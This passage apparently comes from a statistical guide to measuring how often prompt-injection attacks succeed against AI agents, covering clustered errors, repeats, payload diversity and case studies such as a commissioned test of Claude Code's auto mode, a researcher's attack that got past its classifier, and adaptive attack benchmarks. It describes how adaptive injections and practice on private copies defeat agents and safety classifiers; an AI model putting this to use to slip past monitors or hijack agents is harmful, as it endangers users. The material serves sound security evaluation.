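Measured values of ρ vary too widely for a tester to take a standard value from the literature. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.50 to 0.74, but they warn that the pattern may differ in adversarial settings. Two earlier results give a rough idea for attacks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, yet at least half of the successful ones worked again. After one success, a repeat succeeds with probability μ + ρ(1 − μ), so ρ among repeats of one payload was about 0.5 or more. The separate published results for Opus 4.5 fit a two-group model in which 37% of cases are immune and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. That model implies a ρ of only 0.03.

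### A clean test with repeats

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeds. If the 1,000 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.3%. But if ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which reduces the effective sample size to about 182 and raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
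|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.03 | 787 | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

The tester cannot use the results to choose a row. When every attempt fails, the observed variance is zero both between scenarios and within them, so the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero. The same zeros could come from an agent against which attacks have a tiny success rate in every scenario, or from one that always obeys the attacker in 1% of scenarios, because a random sample of 100 scenarios would miss all of those 37% of the time.

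A cautious tester can count each scenario as one observation. If none of 100 scenarios breaks, the upper bound is 3%, whatever ρ is. Strictly, this bound applies to the share of scenarios that would break at least once in ten attempts. The average success rate can't be higher than that share, so the bound covers it too. The scenarios must still be independent. By this standard, a claim of "under 1%" requires 299 scenarios with no successful attack, and running more repeats doesn't reduce that number.

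Putting an effective sample size into the zero-success formula gives only an approximate bound, because ρ doesn't fully determine the chance of seeing no successes. With a ρ of 0.5, the exact bound is 1.0% if success probabilities follow a beta distribution. It is 1.5% if attacks succeed about half the time in a few scenarios and never in the others, which is the worst case for this ρ. The approximation gives 1.6%, which is slightly conservative here.

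In some tests ρ is 1. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined whether a monitor could observe the agent reading the poisoned memory in 141 successful attacks. The answer depended only on how the poison arrived, so it was the same in all 30 trials of a configuration. The 141 successes came from nine configurations, one fewer than the study's preset minimum of ten, and the paper calls this small number a design defect. For comparison, zero failures in 141 independent cases would give an upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate, while zero in nine would give 28%.

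*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory test for programming agents, avoids the problem by choosing its unit of analysis in advance. It runs each of 60 tasks with three random seeds and treats the 180 results as 60 groups, one per task.

### How many repeats to buy

If new scenarios take no effort to write, running each one once gives the most precise average. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example of 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would make it 47% lower than with 100 tasks. Repeats become worthwhile once the tester has used every available scenario, or when writing another one takes much more effort than running it.

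Let C be the cost of writing and checking a scenario and c the cost of one run. A budget T pays for n = T/(C + mc) scenarios. Substituting this into the variance gives:

Var = μ(1 − μ)/T × (C + mc) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplied out, the only parts that depend on m are mcρ, which grows as repeats crowd out scenarios, and C(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal:

m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

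Suppose a scenario costs $50 to write and check, a run costs $2, and ρ is 0.5. The best number of repeats per scenario is √25, or five, and a budget of $6,000 pays for 100 scenarios. For an average success rate of 20%, the standard errors are as follows.

| Repeats of each scenario | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 107 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.1 points |
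| 10 | 85 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 40 | 4.5 points |

Precision hardly changes between three repeats and ten, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough for planning. The best number of repeats would be 15 if ρ were 0.1 and about two if it were 0.9. Miller considers a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ρ is one third. Compared with a single run, two repeats cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths, while an unlimited number would cut it by two thirds.

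The five repeats in the example give the best estimate of the average for the money, but they are too few to estimate the any-success rate at 25 attempts. An unbiased estimate of the any-success rate at k attempts needs at least k repeats of each scenario, and preferably more. A tester also needs more repeats to find out which scenarios are weak. If an attack works 30% of the time in a scenario, three attempts will all fail in 34% of tests.

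A tester who cannot run k attempts per scenario can instead model how success rates vary between scenarios. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to a handful of trials per task, and estimates measures such as pass^60, the chance that 60 trials all succeed. If a trial counts as successful when the agent resists, one minus pass^60 is the attacker's any-success rate over 60 attempts. With ten trials per task, the model's average error for pass^60 was 4.89 points, compared with 11.95 for the simple method of using each task's observed rate. The model did better whenever k was larger than the number of trials, but on two of the three datasets the simple method did better when k was no larger. A tester who can run k trials per scenario therefore has little reason to use the model.

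### Payloads as a third level

Many tests also vary the payload. The average then has variance from the choice of scenarios, the choice of payloads and the repeats. How much variance the payloads add depends on whether all scenarios use the same ones.

Suppose a tester has 200 scenarios and tries five payloads in each, with one run per combination. Of the total variance of 0.16, differences between scenarios account for 0.04, differences between payloads for 0.04, and everything else for 0.08. If the tester writes new payloads for every scenario, the test contains 1,000 payloads and the standard error is:

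√(0.04/200 + 0.04/1,000 + 0.08/1,000) = 1.8 points

If the same five payloads appear in every scenario, the middle term becomes 0.04/5 and the standard error rises to 9.1 points. Adding scenarios would barely help, because the test would still contain only five payloads. A tester who wants the success rate for only those five payloads can leave out the payload term, but the result then doesn't apply to other payloads.

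Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit in ordinary agent tests. Models often ran inside only two or three kinds of surrounding software, and some models did better with one kind than another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the models' ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.097, so testers had to vary the software instead.

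Counting different payloads can also exaggerate how much a test covers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, examined the output of two automated tools that attacked a small Qwen model on 560 pairs of user task and attack goal. PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections on about 385 of the pairs, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282 on about 187, or around 20 for each pair on which an attack succeeded.

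The injections also shared techniques. He, Wang and colleagues used a language model to describe how each injection worked and a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to recurring components. They then scored how well the components explained attacks from a separate collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the tools had kept finding relevant new techniques, the score should have risen as successes accumulated. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages. The researchers conclude that the tools mostly reworded a few techniques. Both tools encouraged variety but measured it by differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

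A low score could also mean that the tools found techniques that the separate collection lacked. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the researchers have not checked the scoring model against human judgement. Retraining the Qwen model on each collection gives some indirect support for the scoring. Unseen attacks hijacked the model in up to 19 of 40 test cases after training on PISmith's larger collection, and in up to 11 of 40 after training on RL-Hammer's. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.1 for that difference, which is weak evidence, although the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three comparisons. The study gives good reason to group payloads by technique, but it doesn't establish how many techniques there were.

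When many payloads are rewordings of the same technique, the effective sample can be much smaller than the number of payloads. Suppose 1,000 payloads, made up of 100 versions of each of ten techniques, all fail, and the correlation ρ within a technique is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, which leaves an effective sample of about 20. The upper bound on the average success rate across techniques of this kind is then 14% instead of 0.3%. Counting each technique as a single trial gives a bound of 26%.

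An uneven mix of techniques shrinks the effective sample further. When groups differ in size, the m in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of payloads. If 910 of the 1,000 payloads use one technique and nine other techniques have ten payloads each, the effective sample is between two and three. Testers can limit this loss by giving each technique equal weight, however many payloads use it.

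The same correction applies to fixed sets of requests. Kaur finds that AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support a claim of "under 1%", but her calculation assumes that the trials are approximately independent. If the 520 requests came in groups of five variations with a ρ of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 173 independent requests.

### Analysing grouped results

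Clustered standard errors are the simplest way to account for groups. When every scenario has the same number of repeats, the tester averages the repeats in each scenario, takes the standard deviation of those averages and divides it by √n. Miller gives a general formula for groups of any size:

SE = (1/N) × √(Σ over groups of (sum of each result's distance from the overall mean)²)

Here N is the total number of results. The formula accounts for correlation by summing the errors within each group before squaring, so errors in the same direction add up. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and a naive one of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the naive one.

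Groups can also nest. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, has 600 requests reworded from 60 originals and runs each request ten times. It averages the ten runs and then groups the requests by original, so the 6,000 runs count as 60 groups. Grouping only by request would account for the similarity between repeats of a request, but not between rewordings of the same original.

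These calculations are easy to mix up. One formula in a paper by Mustahsan and colleagues divides by the number of questions times the number of runs, as if all runs were independent. For GPT-4o's 64 runs on each of GAIA's 53 easiest questions, it would give a margin of ±1.4 points. The paper's results table gives ±8.7, which matches a calculation based on each question's average and is the right margin for a claim about similar questions.

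The cluster bootstrap is useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as an any-success rate or a median. The tester draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, keeps all of each scenario's runs, and recalculates the quantity many times. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared this with drawing individual rows from a dataset of 25,028 rows and 500 questions. Drawing whole questions gave a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.876 to 0.905 for one coverage rate, while drawing rows gave 0.888 to 0.894. For another version of the same measure, drawing whole questions increased the standard deviation by only 9%, so a tester can't assume that the design effect for one quantity applies to another.

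A hierarchical model describes the groups explicitly. For scenario i and payload j, a common form is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + vⱼ

The constant a sets the overall level. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ shift it for each scenario and payload, and the model assumes that each set of shifts follows a bell curve. The model estimates the spread of both curves from the data, so it can separate scenario effects from payload effects even if some combinations are missing. It also pulls extreme results towards the average, so a scenario with no successes in three runs gets a low estimated rate instead of zero. Keller and colleagues used such models on results from 22 language models. According to NIST, the estimates were close to simple averages and had narrower intervals, though the models require more assumptions about the data.

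Analysts who fit hierarchical models often report the intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale of this equation. A tester shouldn't use that value in the design effect, which requires the correlation between trial outcomes recorded as success or failure. The log-odds value is usually much higher when successes are rare.

None of these methods gives a reliable result when a test has no successes. Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap fail at zero, like their ordinary versions. A hierarchical model without a prior pushes its estimate of the success rate towards zero and cannot estimate the spread between scenarios. Hardy and colleagues use Bayesian priors because variance estimates become unstable near 0% and 100%, but when no attack succeeds, the prior largely determines the answer. The bound that counts each scenario once is safer. When there are enough successes, clustered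 standard errors work well for an average over several dozen scenarios or more, and a hierarchical model is worth its extra assumptions if the design has several levels or many gaps.

Grouping can add less uncertainty to comparisons between agents than to individual rates. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in records that agents write for themselves, found a design effect of 3.75 for the rates it measured. For differences between paired conditions, the clustered standard error was only 0.93 to 1.15 times the naive one, because effects shared by runs in a group largely cancelled out.

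### What three repeats can show

Many papers run the whole test three times and report the mean and standard deviation. A standard deviation calculated from three results is very uncertain. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), the social-engineering test described earlier, reported standard deviations of 0 to 11.5 points over three runs. The zero was for GPT-5.4 on one group of tasks, where the average success rate was 33.3%. These figures are consistent with a group of six tasks and two successes in every run. The successes may have come from the same two tasks each time. But if each task had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the three totals would still match one another about 7% of the time. A standard deviation of zero therefore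 doesn't show that the agent behaves consistently.

The paper argues that its main results are stable because they cover many more tasks. That is reasonable for variation between reruns. If the average standard deviation of 7.1 points comes from groups of six to ten tasks, it would shrink to between 1.4 and 1.8 points over the 160 tasks in the Chinese version. However, repeating the same tasks doesn't measure the error from choosing them. The success rates were 16.9% for GPT-6 and 18.1% for GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks, and each rate has a standard error of about 3 points even if all 160 tasks are independent. The tasks are 40 scenarios at four difficulty levels, so if ρ is 0.5 among the four versions of a scenario, the standard error would be nearly 5 points.

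Three repeats are much more useful when the tester keeps the results for each scenario. With 100 scenarios, the repeats provide 100 small estimates of the variance within scenarios. Their average is fairly precise, so the tester can estimate ρ as long as the attack sometimes succeeds. The estimate still needs many groups. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* reports that its design effect did not show up when trials were grouped by random seed and there were only three seeds.

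Estimating ρ from few repeats also requires a correction. Mustahsan and colleagues estimated ρ for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions at 0.686 with two runs per question and 0.629 with 64, and they recommend 8 to 32 runs. Much of the drop comes from their formula, which treats the variance of the question averages as the variance between questions, although noise from the runs adds W/m to it. Subtracting W/m from that variance lowers the two-run estimate of ρ to 0.628. The same correction brings the two-run estimates within 0.02 of the 64-run estimates in five of the paper's six GAIA results. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where correct answers were rare and the corrected two-run estimate is 0.20, compared with 0.30 from 64 runs. Successful attacks on a robust agent are also rare, so estimates of ρ from two or three repeats are least reliable for such agents.

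## When a clean result fails against a new attack

Every upper bound so far applies only to attacks from the same source as those in the test. If an email fails 300 times out of 300, that is little evidence of whether an email someone writes next month, based on a different idea, will also fail. Running the old email another 3,000 times wouldn't make that evidence any stronger.

Suppose a share w of the attacks an agent will meet comes from some other source. Let p be the success rate of attacks like those in the test, and q the success rate of the rest. The overall rate is:

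overall rate = (1 − w) × p + w × q

A clean test limits p, the success rate of the attacks tested, but q, the success rate of untested attacks, could still be anything from 0 to 1. If untested attacks make up 5% of attempts (w = 5%), then 300 independent test attempts with no success are still consistent with an overall success rate as high as 5.9%. With 3,000 clean attempts, the limit falls only to 5.1%, because nearly all of it comes from attacks the tester never tried. Both limits are optimistic, since attackers who notice that the old attacks fail will stop using them, which pushes w towards 1.

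### Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode a classifier checks each action and blocks any it flags as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the result was the same for two other Claude models.

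Zero successes in 720 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.42% on the attack success rate if all the attempts were independent. If each scenario counts once, the bound is 4.1%.

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), reported a new attack that made the same model in the same mode run code he chose. He put its success rate at 60% to 80% on a small sample. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tested three variants five times each. The Clopper–Pearson intervals below use the counts given in Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

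| Runs | Successes | Observed rate | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 3 of 5 | 60% | 14.7% to 94.7% |
| Second variant, one configuration | 3 of 5 | 60% | 14.7% to 94.7% |
| Second variant, other configuration | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| All together | 10 of 15 | 67% | 38.4% to 88.2% |

The last row assumes that the three variants share one success rate. The often-repeated figure of 80% rests on five runs, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 95%. But even the lowest end of these intervals is more than three times the 4.1% bound. An attack with a true rate of 4.1% would succeed in at least three of five runs only about once in 1,600 tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results.

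Both results can be true because the commissioned test bounds the average success rate over scenarios like those 72, whereas Rehberger measured one attack that he had built to work. Suppose 1% of the attacks Trajectory Labs might have written were as strong as his. A random sample of 72 would contain none of them 48% of the time. The average success rate over all the attacks would still be below 1%, but an attacker who knew about a strong one could choose it every time.

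Rehberger's attack may not belong to the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it isn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never follows malicious instructions from the website. The harm comes from the agent's environment. An agent could therefore have a success rate of zero for indirect prompt injection attacks and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack. The two tests also counted different harms. Trajectory Labs looked for irreversible damage such as stolen data or financial fraud, while Rehberger counted an attack as successful if his code ran, which he demonstrated with a harmless program.

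The commissioned test also had a weakness that more runs would not have fixed. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. That matches two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 on each of three models. Even if auto mode made no difference, another 2,160 independent attempts at that rate would produce no successes about 14% of the time. So the zero is decent evidence that the newer models resist attacks built for an older one, but it shows very little about what auto mode adds.

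The attacks did work against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the Codex programming agent. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without safeguards and 5.83% with Codex's own review mode. These rates match 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. With ten runs per scenario, the 42 successes must have come from at least five scenarios, but could have come from only five.

Other tests in Anthropic's post measure the classifier more directly, because they start with an action that is already dangerous. In one, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and let the other 11% through. In another, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. These figures are consistent with the result of 0 in 720, because the classifier's misses matter only if the model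 first tries to do something harmful, and in the commissioned test it almost never did.

When Anthropic published the 0.00% result, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described a different type of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. By Rehberger's account in The Next Web, Anthropic replied that auto mode is there for convenience and that its classifier cannot guarantee security. The original post had also said that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Crosley thinks the reply was honest but that Anthropic should never have marketed the 0.00% as a property of the product. That seems right, because a success rate always depends on both the agent and the attacks tried on it.

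### Six thousand failed emails

A test with many attackers can leave the same gap. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak secrets. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a prompt that prohibited revealing credentials or running commands based on anything in an email.

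What the challenge bounds depends on what one counts.

| Unit | Observations without a success | 95% upper bound | What the bound describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6,000 | 0.05% | One email from a crowd like this one |
| Participant | 2,000 | 0.15% | One participant's whole effort, about three emails on average |
| Assistant | 1 | 95% | Other assistants, with other prompts and secrets |

The participant row is safer to rely on than the email row, since people presumably learn from their own failures and reuse their own ideas. Both rows are valid only if the assistant read every email. Google suspended the account at one point because of the volume of mail, so fewer emails may have reached the assistant. If it had read only half, the bound per email would double to 0.1%.

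These are low rates for an email assistant, and Willison sees the outcome as a sign that the companies' training against injections is working. He still wouldn't use such an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. His caution is justified, because if one person in 1,000 could reliably break this assistant, a random crowd of 2,000 would include no such person about 14% of the time. This crowd may also have included few skilled people because they had more worthwhile things to do.

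### Fixed attacks and adapted ones

Experiments that change the attack but keep the agent the same can show how much a result depends on the attack. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in a simulated office. CAISI then measured them on tasks it had set aside, so the increase can't come from fitting the attacks to the tasks in the final test. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace chat settings, which they weren't designed for.

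Selecting the strongest attack may slightly exaggerate its success rate, but hardly by 70 points. The example also shows a problem with tracking progress using a fixed set of attacks. This version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than the previous version did, so a tester who used only those attacks would have seen a real improvement but missed the remaining weakness.

*BrowseSafe++* gives the attacker more help. Each of its 1,024 tasks starts with an injection, usually one the researchers found on a live website. If the injection fails, a program identifies which parts of the attacker's goal the agent did not carry out, a language model reviews the agent's steps, and another model rewrites the injection. The attacker can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The environment returns to the same saved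 state before each attempt, and the search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

The earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used four of these results. The full set also shows how much of the rise could come from repetition alone. The third column below gives the upper limit on success from 64 independent repeats of an attack with the original success rate.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Ceiling for 64 plain repeats | Revised, up to 64 attempts |
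|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the revised attacks succeeded far more often than repetition could explain. GPT-5.5's 0.49% rests on five successes in 1,024 tasks, but even if the true rate were 1.1%, near the top of its 95% interval, the ceiling for repetition would be about 52%. For the other four agents, these figures alone aren't enough to separate the effect of revision from that of repetition. Plain repeats would probably fall well short of the ceiling, since some tasks are much harder to attack than others, but the table doesn't show this. A control in which the attacker sent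 the original injection 64 times, unchanged, would separate the two effects.

The tasks clearly differed in how easy they were to attack. Attackers broke Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those they also broke all six other agents. If success on one agent were unrelated to success on another, attackers would have broken all seven on only about 127 tasks.

*BrowseSafe++* also cites Nasr and others (2025), who showed that an agent can resist fixed attack texts and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks therefore shouldn't be surprising or very reassuring when the developer has had time to train against attacks of that kind.

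### How much help a test should give the attacker

Real attackers often lack the advantages that attackers have in these tests. Someone who hides text in a web page usually can't see why the agent ignored it, reset the agent's environment, or try 64 versions on the same user doing the same task. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* did all three, and optimised each injection on the same task used to score it. Against GPT-5.5, this process succeeded at least once on 65.23% of tasks. A web page with one fixed injection and no feedback would succeed much less often.

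The risk of detection limits any long campaign. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, an attacker has only a 0.1% chance of reaching the 64th attempt. In the email challenge, the volume of mail alone was enough to get an account suspended. An attack that takes 60 attempts to succeed may be useless when someone is monitoring the attacker.

On this view, the first column of the *BrowseSafe++* table is closer to ordinary risk, because most of those injections came from real websites and nobody had tuned them to the agent. So an agent browsing the web today probably faces attacks that succeed a few percent of the time or less.

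But an attacker who practises on a private copy does get resets and transcripts, and anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent. The value of that practice depends on whether an attack developed on one copy works on another. CAISI's attacks carried over to new tasks and new settings on the same model. Trajectory Labs' attacks had to carry over to a different model, and they mostly failed on the newer Claude models but did better on GPT-5.6 Sol. Generous conditions are therefore reasonable for testing a widely available agent whose users have predictable tasks, but less so for a private agent whose tools and defences outsiders cannot copy.

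The two numbers apply to different attackers, so neither is the true one. The commissioned test of auto mode assumed an attacker who could practise only on an older model, and *BrowseSafe++* assumed one who could practise on the target itself. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle payments needs to know which kind of attacker it expects.

### Naming the attacker and the budget

A tester can't show that an agent resists all attacks, but can show that it resists a particular attacker with a particular budget. The claim has to say who or what wrote the attacks, what the attacker knew, which model the attacker practised on, what feedback came back after a failure, and how many attempts were allowed. For the auto mode test, it might read as follows:

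> Trajectory Labs optimised attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for Opus 5. In scenarios like the 72 tested, such attacks succeed against Opus 5 in auto mode less than 4.1% of the time on average (95% confidence).

This still assumes that the 72 scenarios resemble a random sample of their kind. It is much less impressive than 0.00%, but Rehberger's result doesn't contradict it.

The scenarios in the final test should be new to the developer, the attacker, or both, depending on the claim. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic so that Anthropic could not tune the product to them. CAISI kept its final tasks out of the development of the attacks, so that the success rate would show whether the attacks worked on tasks they weren't written for. Apollo checked a repair by giving Anthropic one set of successful attacks, waiting for the improved classifier, and retesting with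 a set that Anthropic never had. Auto mode then caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Without the hidden set, nobody could have told a general improvement from a patch for the attacks Apollo had handed over. Both sets came from Apollo, though, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would catch attacks designed by someone else.

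If the attacker may revise payloads during the final test, each campaign counts only once, however many attempts it includes, so the test needs many rollouts. With 64 attempts per scenario, a claim of "under 5%" requires 59 clean scenarios and up to 3,776 rollouts, and a claim of "under 1%" requires 299 clean scenarios and up to 19,136 rollouts.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attacker succeeds against another target. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker that had a 30.66% success rate against Sonnet 5 had a 95.41% success rate against Kimi K2, so the lower figure isn't simply due to a weak attacker. For a claim about a safeguard, the best comparison is the same agent with the safeguard off. If the attacks on Opus 5 had succeeded 30% of the time without auto mode, a zero success rate with it would have been strong evidence that auto mode works.

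Of these measures, only using several independent attackers widens the range of attacks much. Each team counts as one observation here, however many attempts it makes. If ten teams with different methods all fail, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 26%. If only one team tries and fails, the upper bound is 95%. Near-duplicate payloads from one tool can't replace a second team, for the reasons given in the previous section.

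The claim also needs a version and a date. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. Crosley notes that by early September, version 2.1.257 had narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. It is unclear from the release notes whether this change would stop Rehberger's attack. Rerunning the attack would settle that, but it would not test the newer version against a new attack, because Rehberger's is already known.

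## Reading a published result

Most people who have to judge an agent's resistance to attacks will read a developer's table instead of running a test. They can still check much of the table, because they can usually calculate the number of successes from the percentage and the sample size. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is a good example. It covers four tests of indirect prompt injection, and most of its results include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

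| Test | Attacker | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Shade, optimised on these scenarios | 14 | 200 | None, or probes |
| Coding | Shade, optimised on these scenarios against earlier models | 40 | 200 | None, or probes |
| Browser use | Professional red-teamers | 129 | 10 | None, or auto mode |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 saved attacks from a competition | 28 | 1, 10 or 15 | None on Claude, unknown on other models |

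Shade is an automated attack tool made by Gray Swan. Probes are programs that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran most models with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

### Computer use: fifteen successes in one scenario

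With thinking on and no safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test succeeded 0.54% of the time. The test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each, so about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these successes were in one scenario, so the success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

No scenario had a success rate close to the average of 0.54%. If the weak scenario's 7.5% success rate stayed the same across attempts, an attacker who found that scenario would have a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Shade revises its attacks as it goes, so its success rate may have been below 7.5% on early attempts and above it on later ones.

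The average is also much less precise than you would expect from 2,800 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.30% to 0.88%. But the rate would have been zero if Anthropic had left out the weak scenario, and a second scenario like it would have doubled the rate. The standard error clustered by scenario is 0.54 percentage points, as large as the rate. The share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded, one in 14, has a 95% interval of 0.2% to 34%.

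When the probes were turned on, successes fell from 15 to 7 with thinking and rose from 11 to 12 without it. Anthropic rightly treats the rise as noise. The fall is only slightly better evidence of a real effect. If both the 15 and the 7 came from the same scenario, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

The probes lowered the share of successful attempts in six of the table's seven combinations of model and thinking setting. But across all seven, attackers with 200 attempts broke 33 scenarios with the probes off and the same number with them on.

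Percentages can hide how few scenarios a result rests on. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on computer use succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the 21-point drop is a difference of three scenarios. Even if the eight scenarios where attacks succeeded with safeguards were all among the 11 where they succeeded without them, McNemar's paired test gives a p-value of 0.25.

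### Coding: comparing results without the details

Attackers broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios with thinking on (Clopper–Pearson interval 19% to 49%) and 8 with it off (9% to 36%). The intervals overlap widely, but both results come from the same 40 scenarios, so a paired test could still find a difference.

McNemar's test requires the number of scenarios where attacks succeeded in only one setting, which the card doesn't give. A reader can still calculate the two extremes. The difference is most convincing if the eight scenarios where attacks succeeded without thinking also had successful attacks with it, because then the outcome changed in five scenarios, all in the same direction. It is least convincing if no scenario had successful attacks in both settings.

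| Comparison in the coding test | Scenarios broken | p-value with the most overlap | p-value with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking on or off | 13 and 8 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Opus 5 with thinking, probes off or on | 13 and 4 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, both with thinking | 13 and 7 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Mythos 5, probes off or on | 8 and 11 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The test therefore shows that the probes help Opus 5 when thinking is on, although the evidence is barely sufficient if the overlap was small. It doesn't show that thinking makes Opus 5 easier to attack, whatever the overlap was. It may or may not support Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 is somewhat less robust than Claude Sonnet 5 in coding, and telling which would require the results for each scenario.

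In the last row, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded at least once in eight scenarios with the probes off and in 11 with them on, while the number of successful attempts went from about 36 to about 33. A safeguard that only flags suspicious text shouldn't help the attacker, but chance can easily produce this result. Suppose that attempts succeed 4% of the time in three scenarios, 0.5% of the time in ten, and never in the rest. On average, 200 attempts on each scenario would produce 34 successes spread over about nine scenarios, close to what Anthropic observed. Each scenario with a 0.5% rate has a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, so two identical tests would often differ in which of those ten had a success. The number of scenarios with a success would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

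Noise doesn't fully explain the probes' weak result for Mythos 5, though. If the attempts were independent, the drop from 36 successes to 33 would be compatible with anything from a 43% cut in the success rate to a 47% increase. With thinking, Opus 5 went from 45 successes to 14, a cut of about two thirds, which is larger than that range allows. Clustering makes the range for Mythos 5 wider, but the card still has no evidence that the probes protected it in coding.

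Opus 5 lost 8 of the 40 scenarios, while Opus 4.8 lost 38 with thinking turned off. Luck can't explain a difference that large, but the attacker may explain part of it. Shade practised on "a previous set of models" before it was used on the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, Shade had built its attacks for the older model, which is the same weakness as in the commissioned test of auto mode.

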